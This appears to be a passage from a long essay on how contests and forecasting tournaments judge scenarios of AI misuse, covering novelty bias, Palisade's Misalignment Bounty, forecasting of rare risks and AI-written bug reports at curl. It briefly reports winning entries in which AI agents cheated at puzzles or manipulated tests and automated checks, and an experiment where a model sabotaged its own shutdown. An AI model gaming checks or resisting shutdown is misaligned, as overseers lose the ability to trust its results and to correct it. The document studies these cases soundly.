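*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 research proposals on diseases of the hormone system, and the top 12 each won $2,500. The organisers gave each of 142 medical researchers 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Judges and entrants didn't know one another's names.

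Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty without relying on the judges. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of the proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of those pairs were new, its share would be 9%.

Going from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowered the expected score by 2.67 points (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 3.9), or about one standard deviation of the scores. The estimate comes from the 689 scores for proposals by the university's own researchers, whose publication records Boudreau and colleagues could take into account. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

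The organisers assigned judges at random but couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues accept that possibility, but argue that truly risky projects should also have produced more widely spread scores, since some of them succeed. They found no extra spread.

Organisations with many suggestions to read show a similar preference for the familiar. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. They measured the content, structural and personal distance between each suggestion and the organisation, and found that each kind of distance independently reduced the chance that the organisation paid attention to the suggestion. The effects differed in size, but all grew stronger as the number of suggestions increased.

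In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy emails first. He adds that many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, which encourages staff to pick those that need the least work. He recommends aiming for 100 ideas from a very diverse group rather than 10,000 from anybody.

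Crowding would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of a large field. If ten times as many similar people enter, they will send in about ten times as many unusual scenarios. The organiser will notice fewer unusual scenarios than before only if the judges' chance of noticing each one falls below a tenth of what it was. Piezunka's advice makes most sense when the extra entrants are all alike and add few unusual ideas.

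Judges may also prefer an idea just because they have seen it before. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, point out that an idea can be new to an organisation but familiar to the person judging it. They asked 210 employees of a car manufacturer to rate ten ideas each. Each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale went with a rating about 0.2 points higher. When the employees saw one randomly chosen idea again, their average rating of its value rose from 2.59 to 3.57.

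That is a large jump for a second reading. There was no control group, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the other ideas in between. A laboratory experiment on 283 students, which varied familiarity at random, also found that familiar ideas got better ratings. But repetition doesn't seem to help that much every time, since OpenAI's graders read many entries about persuasion without coming to favor them.

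### Why the results differ

The organisers of the medical competition asked judges only about impact, whereas the executives and the language specialists had to score novelty. *Innovating with Generative AI* reviews evidence that people who say they value creativity still associate new ideas with impracticality. Having to score novelty may make judges give it some credit before that association dominates their judgement.

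The studies also measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs, while the other two studies used the judges' own opinions. A proposal so unusual that the judges misunderstood it would count as novel by its keywords, but the judges might not have called it novel. The two sets of results could both be right, because judges may reward novelty they recognise and penalise novelty they can't follow.

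Even experts disagree about what is novel. In *More knowledge causes a focused attention deployment pattern*, seven experts rated the novelty of the same ideas for audio speakers, and the correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.26 to 0.63. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), experts sorted 51 research ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and they disagreed partly because the line between the first two categories is subjective. Reviewers may also miss what is new in a paper if its authors don't promote it enough, according to *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026).

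In a scenario contest that scores uniqueness, a moderately unusual entry probably does best, because it is new enough to stand out and familiar enough for a judge to see how it could happen. The titles of OpenAI's winners fit this guess. Blackmail, ransomware and plane crashes are familiar harms, and the novelty presumably lay in what the AI contributed.

### Palisade's eight criteria

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* advises organisers to pay particular attention to prize criteria. Palisade published all of its criteria for the Misalignment Bounty, which makes it the best-documented AI case. The contest ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025 and drew 295 submissions. The judges awarded $3,750 to nine of them: one prize of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

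The bounty is better evidence of how criteria shape a choice than of how judges handle a scenario they can't test, because it excluded misuse by people and Palisade could run every submission. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

| Criterion | What Palisade asked for | What it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Viral potential | An interesting story that people will share | Vivid incidents with a twist |
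| Real AI capabilities | Something AI can do now or soon | Present dangers over distant ones |
| Clear threat | A danger that non-experts grasp easily | Harms that people already fear |
| Genuine impact | Real harm or an ethical violation | Visible damage over near misses |
| Spontaneous occurrence | No contrived prompts or deliberate abuse | Misbehaviour during ordinary work |
| Novelty | A fresh angle, avoiding well-known cases | New settings and new twists |
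| Clear explanation | A scenario that fits in two or three sentences | Single events with an obvious cause |
| Plausibility | No impossible breaches or legal impossibilities | Settings that the judges understand |

Only one of the eight judging criteria directly rewards novelty, and at least three (clear threat, clear explanation and plausibility) make it easier for a familiar idea to score well. This suited Palisade, which wanted examples that would raise public awareness. An organiser looking for unknown dangers would need different criteria.

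The winners were less varied than one might expect from the novelty criterion. Two of the nine, *o3 Number Guess* and *GPT-5 Number Guess*, used the same guessing game with different AI models. In at least six, the agent cheated at a puzzle or manipulated a test or an automated check. Turtayev and colleagues had named cheating at chess as a well-known case to avoid, so the judges apparently counted a known kind of misbehaviour in a new setting as a fresh angle.

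That pattern may come from the entrants, who may have submitted many cheating scenarios because they are easy to set up in an isolated test environment. Palisade has put the submissions online, so anyone could sort the other 286 by topic and compare them with the winners. If a fifth of all submissions were about cheating, a random draw would give six or more such winners only about 0.3% of the time, so the judges' taste would be the likely cause. If two-thirds were about cheating, a random draw could easily produce the same result.

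The checking could also have removed some unusual entries. Turtayev and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an AI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A single run would miss behaviour that rare 93% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 48% of the time. Entrants could also refine a submission until it met the criteria, which would have favoured people patient enough to find a prompt that worked reliably.

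### Contests judged on changing the organiser's mind

An organiser can also reward entries for changing what it believes. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, tried this with its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. It asked for new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely that AI was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest received 135 submissions and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000.

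At least four of the six winning titles suggest that advanced AI is less dangerous or further off. They include *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. One would expect this when the organiser is already worried, because an essay that agrees with it can do little to change its view. OpenAI's form, by contrast, had no place to argue that a feared misuse wouldn't work.

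A contest of this kind can also reward new evidence about an old threat. Suppose an organiser puts the chance of a familiar attack at 2% and has never thought of a stranger one. Entry A shows that the familiar attack is much easier than it looked, which raises the estimate to 10%. Entry B introduces the stranger attack, which the organiser puts at 0.5%. If the two attacks would do equal damage, A has added 16 times as much expected harm to the organiser's picture (8 percentage points against 0.5). A judge scoring uniqueness would still prefer B. (These figures are invented.)

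The weakness is that the judges decide whether an entry has changed their own minds. Schukraft says the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, which suggests some openness. He also says a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calling the write-up the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The award was larger than any prize in the contest. It was made outside the contest, so the recent challenge that Open Philanthropy considered best did not come through the open call.

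In a much smaller scheme, the organiser fixed the topics in advance. *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* offered $20 for the best evidence on each point in a set list, with $50 bonuses for especially strong evidence. Such a call can test ideas the organiser already has, but it gives nobody a reason to raise a new subject.

### How a list of winners can mislead

Even with fair and careful judges, the winners can give a false impression of the entries. Suppose 90 scenarios each get 1, 2 or 3 points for novelty and another 1, 2 or 3 for plausibility. Each of the nine combinations has ten entries, so the two scores are unrelated. The judges add the scores and give awards to the 30 entries that total 5 or more.

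| Novelty score | Average plausibility, all entries | Average plausibility, winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no winners |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Among the winners, more novel scenarios tend to score lower for plausibility (a correlation of −0.5), but among all entries the two scores are uncorrelated. This is an example of Berkson's paradox, and it arises because an entry with only 2 points for novelty needs full marks for plausibility to win, while an entry with 3 can win with a lower plausibility score.

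*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* found a correlation of only −0.073 between novelty and feasibility in unfiltered research ideas, which suggests that the trade-off between them can be very weak. Misuse scenarios may differ, because criminals tend to repeat what works. An organiser would have to check all the entries to find out, since past winners alone might wrongly suggest that novel scenarios tend to be far-fetched and lead the organiser to tell the next judges to be wary of them.

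The second effect concerns high scores. A score reflects partly the entry and partly luck, such as which judge read it and in what mood. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between entries. If an organiser knows the reliability, its best estimate of an entry's true quality is

true quality = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose plausibility scores average 50 and have a reliability of 0.5. An entry that scores 70 then has an expected true plausibility of 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Since the winners are the high scorers, as a group they will usually be less plausible than their scores suggest.

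A reliability of 0.5 is a realistic figure. In the medical competition, differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in individual scores. Treating that as the reliability *r* of one judge, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This gives a reliability of about 0.51 for the average of three judges' scores and 0.83 for 14. Each proposal in the competition had about 14 judges, so the averages were fairly reliable, yet the most novel proposals still scored badly. Averaging reduces random error but not any bias that the judges share.

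The same formula might justify judges' caution about novelty. Suppose their scores have a reliability of 0.8 for familiar scenarios and 0.3 for strange ones. If one of each scores 70, the familiar one has an expected true quality of 66 and the strange one 56. But if both score 30, the expected values are 34 and 44, so the strange one should rank higher. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust both low and high scores for strange ideas. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that judges disagreed more about novel proposals, which counts against the assumption that those scores were less reliable.

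### Would different judging help?

Blind scoring, the easiest remedy, can stop judges favouring people they know, but it doesn't stop them marking down unfamiliar ideas. The judges in the medical competition didn't know who had written the proposals, and the most novel ones still did badly.

Having separate panels judge novelty and likelihood would follow Carpenter and colleagues' advice to separate imagining from estimating. The organiser's staff could assess novelty, since they know which scenarios they already have, and outside specialists could assess likelihood. No trial seems to have compared this with a single panel in a scenario contest, and the closest evidence is about mixing kinds of expertise.

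*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. Compared with single-field specialists, evaluators whose expertise spanned several fields gave higher novelty scores and similar feasibility scores, while people from neighbouring fields gave higher scores for both. The study recommends having specialists screen for feasibility first, then having people with broader knowledge look for potential. Higher novelty scores don't prove better judgement, however. The recommended order could also be risky in a scenario contest, because specialists may throw out a strange scenario before anyone else reads it. Boudreau and colleagues found that judges whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than judges whose expertise was furthest from it.

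With two panels, the organiser still has to combine their scores, and the method can change the winner. *Drivers and Consequences of Narrative Transportation* describes Poetz and Schreier's procedure, which multiplies the scores for novelty, benefit and feasibility. Multiplying favours entries with balanced scores. For example, on a seven-point scale, an entry with 7 for novelty and 2 for plausibility beats one with 4 for each if the organiser adds the two scores (9 against 8), but loses if the organiser multiplies them (14 against 16). An organiser that wants unusual ideas could instead set a minimum plausibility score and use novelty to rank the entries that meet it.

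Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching judges about their own limits and giving them an objective measure of each proposal's novelty. AI models could supply such a measure cheaply, but so far they disagree too. In *rTaste* (2026), two models searched the literature to judge whether each of 415 proposed experiments was distinct from earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 387 distinct and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 298 distinct. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) varied the instructions, the related work shown to the model and the format of the idea, and also found AI judgements of novelty unstable. A list of the closest earlier scenarios would probably help judges more than a score, because they could check it themselves.

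*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites work that attributes the low ratings of novel proposals to reviewers' fixation on feasibility and possible pitfalls. Organizers could get around this fixation by studying a random sample of losing entries as seriously as the winners. This would be better than awarding prizes at random, which would weaken the incentive to write a good entry.

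Such a sample would also show how much the judges miss. If an organiser studied 30 losing entries and found none that deserved follow-up, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the losing entries did. Nobody appears to have tried this in a scenario contest. People other than the judges should study the sample, because the method would work only if they could recognise an important scenario that the judges had rejected.

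## How well can people judge whether a scenario is likely?

A separate panel to judge likelihood would help only if its members could estimate it. A well-written scenario makes that harder, because the details that make it convincing also make it less probable.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has only a 33% chance of working (0.8<sup>5</sup>). With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). A reader who agrees that each step is likely to work may well conclude that the plan would probably succeed.

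The general rule is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(B)

An entrant who adds a motive, a target and a date to a scenario can't make the whole scenario more likely, and will nearly always make it less likely.

### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known test describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. When another group chose which statement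 to bet on, 56% still picked the second.

Some other experiments are closer to a scenario contest. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%. The longer scenario got an estimate more than three times as high, even from people who used scenarios in their work.

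Adding a motive has a similar effect, and misuse scenarios nearly always include one. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman convicted of smuggling and asked students to rank several possible police findings about him by likelihood. Half the students saw the statement that he had killed an employee. The rest saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and on average they ranked their statement higher than the first half did, even though he could have had other reasons to kill.

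Expertise in the subject did little to prevent the mistake. Doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood made it 91% of the time. Training in statistics helped more, at least when the two statements were easy to compare. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got the Linda question wrong.

These results don't show which of the two estimates was wrong. In a further experiment, one group of students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, while another put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The earthquake story may have been too persuasive, or the first group may have forgotten about earthquakes and guessed too low. If the first group did forget, the scenario was a useful reminder, and a sensible reader would raise the estimate for floods in general. Tversky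 and Kahneman allow for both errors. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

They also point out that people tend to favour a single chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. That matters for misuse. If there were ten independent routes to the same harm and each had an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 68%. A judge could correctly call all ten stories improbable and still be wrong to dismiss the danger. (Real routes are rarely independent, since one good defence may block several.)

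### Does the wording explain it?

One objection is that the experimenters' questions were ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, so a person asked about "bank tellers and feminists" might reasonably count everyone who is either. Ralph Hertwig, who made this argument, tested it with Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments. In each, separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a given description.

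| What participants judged | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | Clearer wording ("and are") |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description and one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| The description alone | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| The description, ranked among five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Clearer wording removed the effect only when people saw the description on its own. Kahneman suggested that people are more inclined to judge by overall resemblance when they compare items, and think more analytically when they see only one. Contest judges mostly compare entries with one another, so if he is right, they are more prone to the effect.

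A larger replication found less support for the wording objection. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked the question of 1,032 people, who saw each description alone. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the ambiguous wording and 19.6 for the clearer one. The effect was about half a standard deviation, and the clearer wording did not reduce it.

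But the effect did not appear with a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. People estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent because the second group is part of the first. Extra detail can therefore mislead people, but it doesn't always. Tversky and Kahneman had said that they designed their problems to bring out the error, so its frequency in their experiments doesn't show how often it occurs elsewhere.

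The same research suggests that people make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher, because the second group is part of the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When they were asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

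Those students could see both the broad category and the narrow one, but a judge in a scenario contest sees only the narrow one, because that is all the entrant has written. An organiser could supply the broad category by asking the judge, before reading an entry about a particular fraud, to estimate how many out of 100 years like this one would see any AI-assisted fraud on that scale. The judge would then have to give the entry a lower estimate or explain why the first one was wrong.

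### The effect of imagining something

Reading a scenario also means picturing it, which can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Neither group had received new evidence about the election, so the difference came from imagining the outcome.

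In Carroll's second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, also asking students to explain the imagined event made no further difference.

Later researchers found similar results for personal events. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The paper attributes such results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining an event can also lower the estimate when the event is hard to picture. A judge who tries and fails to picture a slow failure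 in an obscure financial system may therefore conclude that it is unlikely.

Emotion also seems to affect how plausible people find a scenario. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters with people they knew. The students then imagined half of them again several times and rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating for unpleasant encounters from 2.27 to 2.77. The average for neutral ones rose from 2.66 to 2.79, which could be chance. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in arousal.

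That is a small study of everyday life, and picturing an awkward meeting with a friend is quite different from assessing a cyberattack. Still, all these results suggest that a frightening contest finalist may come to seem more plausible after the judges discuss it five times, in a way that a dull one doesn't. Schneier pointed to the same biases when he argued against hiring novelists. Judges could easily write down a probability after one reading, before any discussion.

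### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments go further and check such probabilities against what happens, usually with the squared-error score, which is called the Brier score. If an event has a true probability *p* and somebody forecasts *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right remains even for a perfect forecaster. The second is the penalty for being wrong, and for rare events it is tiny. If the true probability is 0.1%, the penalty for forecasting 1% is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The penalty for forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% is 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Anyone competing for a good score therefore has more to gain from working on a close election than from refining estimates of rare catastrophes.

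Errors in small probabilities matter to an organiser ranking dangers by expected loss. A $10 billion harm has an expected loss of $100 million if its probability is 1%, and $10 million if it is 0.1%. A tenfold error like this barely changes the score, but it could move a threat from the top of the list to the bottom.

A logarithmic score helps somewhat. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability they gave to what happened. The tenfold error adds about 0.0067 to the penalty on average and the election error adds about 0.020, so the tenfold error counts about a third as much as the election error, instead of less than a hundredth as much.

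No formula can make up for missing outcomes, though. Suppose a tournament asks about 38 unrelated disasters. If each has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 68% chance that none of them will. If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to 96%. Most likely nothing happens in either case, and the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than the one who said 1%, whichever of them was right. About 300 such disasters would have to fail to happen before the 1% forecast began to look wrong (0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%). Even then, the result would only show that the forecasts were too high as a group, not which scenarios were most likely.

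Many AI misuse scenarios also depend on the same advance in what models can do, so 300 of them may amount to only about 20 independent ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked participants to forecast such dangers. They included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology. The invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers to begin by filling in a form about their views on existential risk. Because the experts had volunteered to spend months on the subject, they may have been more worried about it than their colleagues.

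The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament designed to reward people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts, which could be checked immediately. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but a group with a shared blind spot would still do well.

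The two groups disagreed widely. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100, as summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
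| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will show they were wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

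If the two camps make similar predictions about the next three years, people can't use what happens in those years to judge which camp is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that the organisers could score by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in climate technology. This weakens the superforecasters' case to the extent that their low estimates of AI risk depended on expecting slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' estimates were right, because AI could progress quickly without causing a catastrophe.

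Both groups were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. An organiser choosing a panel to judge likelihood therefore has good reason to prefer either group to volunteers, but little reason to prefer one group to the other.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most benchmarks. But it was too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and the best result was 82%. A panel judging a cyberattack scenario in early 2025 would probably have underestimated the models attackers soon had.

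AI systems can now do some of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system outranks superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. This is a recent change. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professionals finished ahead of a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters to mid-2025. An AI forecaster that is cheap to run could estimate a probability for every entry in a contest, not just the finalists. But AI systems' track record comes from questions that resolve quickly, so their forecasts of misuse scenarios, like people's, have few outcomes to be checked against.

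### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

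This is a better question than "is this scenario plausible?" because it separates the risk AI adds from the risk that already existed. It also covers every route to such an epidemic, so vivid details can't inflate the answer, and it gives an organiser something to watch for. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a model had already matched the virologists by the time the study came out, although most of the experts had not expected that until after 2030.

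As with other rare dangers, a decade without an incident would do little to test these figures. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial, so their accuracy could be checked. The trial, run by a group called Active Site, measured how much access to language models improves people's skill at laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved much closer together.

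Four months of argument in 2022 had failed to bring forecasters' estimates closer together. Seeing the results of an experiment probably explains part of the later agreement, but the forecasters also saw one another's estimates, and people often drift towards the average of a group. The question was also narrower than the fate of humanity by 2100, and easier to agree on.

The trial tested one step, whether a model makes people better at the practical work, but not whether anybody would try. Judges in a scenario contest can still use this approach by dividing a scenario into steps, finding the step they disagree about most, and asking whether a safe experiment could settle it.

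### Who writes the questions?

A forecasting tournament can assess only the dangers that its questions cover. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave no probability to dangers that its questions left out, and better forecasting would not have changed that. In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, forecasters assess imagined catastrophes but do not uncover unimagined ones.

Question writers also leave out some of the threats they think of. A question needs a deadline and an outcome that everyone will accept, which favours sudden, countable harms such as deaths and thefts over a gradual loss of trust. It must also be safe to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that concern about information hazards kept a question on biological risk out of the main tournament. The organisers instead asked about catastrophes from engineered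 and natural pathogens in a separate survey, without the months of discussion that other subjects received.

Open calls and tournaments could therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, with open calls supplying scenarios and tournaments supplying probabilities. The hard part is turning a scenario into a forecasting question. One of OpenAI's winning titles concerned interference with a patient's medical dosage. A question that kept every detail of the winner's plan would almost certainly resolve "no", even if many hospitals suffered similar attacks. A better question might be whether, by the end of 2028, any national health authority will attribute ten or more deaths to deliberate, AI-assisted tampering with doses. The question's writer must decide which details are essential, and that choice can easily change the probability by a factor of ten.

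Some questions are also more informative than others. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, calls for accurate answers to "probative questions", which shed light on the larger risk. One way to find them is to ask forecasters in advance how much an answer would change their estimates. In the laboratory study, forecasters said the risk of an outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

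Suppose the current estimate is 0.3% a year and forecasters see a 10% chance of that result (an invented figure). The estimate would then rise to 0.6% if the trial found it, and should fall to about 0.27% if it didn't, because the two possibilities have to average out at today's figure:

0.1 × 0.6% + 0.9 × 0.27% ≈ 0.3%

A trial is worth paying for if its result could double forecasters' estimate of how likely a scenario is. If they would say 0.3% whatever the answer, the question can be left out, even if it sounds interesting.

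Organisers want scenarios to be informative as well as accurate. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the value of a message is how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. By that measure, a warning with a 1% chance of being right can be worth more than a safe but uninformative prediction. Forecasters scored on accuracy have almost no reason to raise such a warning, and entrants competing for a prize for unusual ideas have no reason to say that theirs has only a 1% chance. An organiser could ask for separate estimates of how probable a scenario is and how much it would change the organiser's plans if true, so that a high figure for one isn't mistaken for a high figure for the other.

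Forecasters can also estimate how much the list of questions has missed. An organiser could ask them how likely it is that the most damaging AI misuse of the next year will fall outside every category on its list. The outcome would be known within a year or so, and a forecast of 30% would be a good reason to hold another open call.

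## What changes when AI writes the submissions?

Another open call would now receive many entries written with AI. Bug bounties had this problem first, and the best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool whose maintainers ended their bug bounty.

### What happened at curl

Before 2025, the curl team, led by the project's founder Daniel Stenberg, confirmed over 15% of the security reports it received as real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled and the confirmed share fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that often didn't exist.

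By December 2025, while the bounty was still paying, careful people were already getting good results from AI. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that month that two of the week's six reports were plainly AI-generated junk. But AI tools had also found all three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

The curl maintainers stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved their reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for hosting code. Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and the maintainers returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports were much better from then on.

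| Period | Cash reward? | Volume of reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports identified real vulnerabilities. At the April 2026 rate, 200 reports would arrive in the time it took to receive 100 in 2025, and 30 to 32 of them would identify real vulnerabilities, more than six times as many as before.

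The maintainers' workload grew because they still had to read the other 170 or so reports. Many were useful, since about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 pointed to an ordinary bug with no security risk. But by May the project was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg (2026) describes in *The pressure* how he spent almost all his working time on them. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so it could rest.

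### Money or better tools?

One explanation for the recovery is that ending the bounty drove away people who submitted unchecked AI output hoping to be paid. The other is that AI tools became good enough to find real flaws, so even careless users had something worth reporting.

The best evidence that better tools caused the improvement is that quality rose at many projects at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted in early April. The kernel has no bounty of its own, so removing a bounty can't explain the change there. When Stenberg asked other open-source developers, people from more than 25 projects reported the same trend.

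The best evidence that payment attracts poor submissions comes from paying programmes, because some of them still received mostly junk after the tools had improved. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled in three weeks of March 2026 and that most were poor. Google made the same complaint about one of its bounties in October. If better tools alone explained curl's improvement, these programmes should have improved too.

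The curl case doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the bounty ended only about a month before the tools seem to have improved. The project also changed its reporting platform twice in those weeks. HackerOne records each user's past reports, which may discourage careless reporting. Both explanations could be partly right. Without a bounty, people who didn't care whether their reports were true had less reason to send them, and those who did care had better tools.

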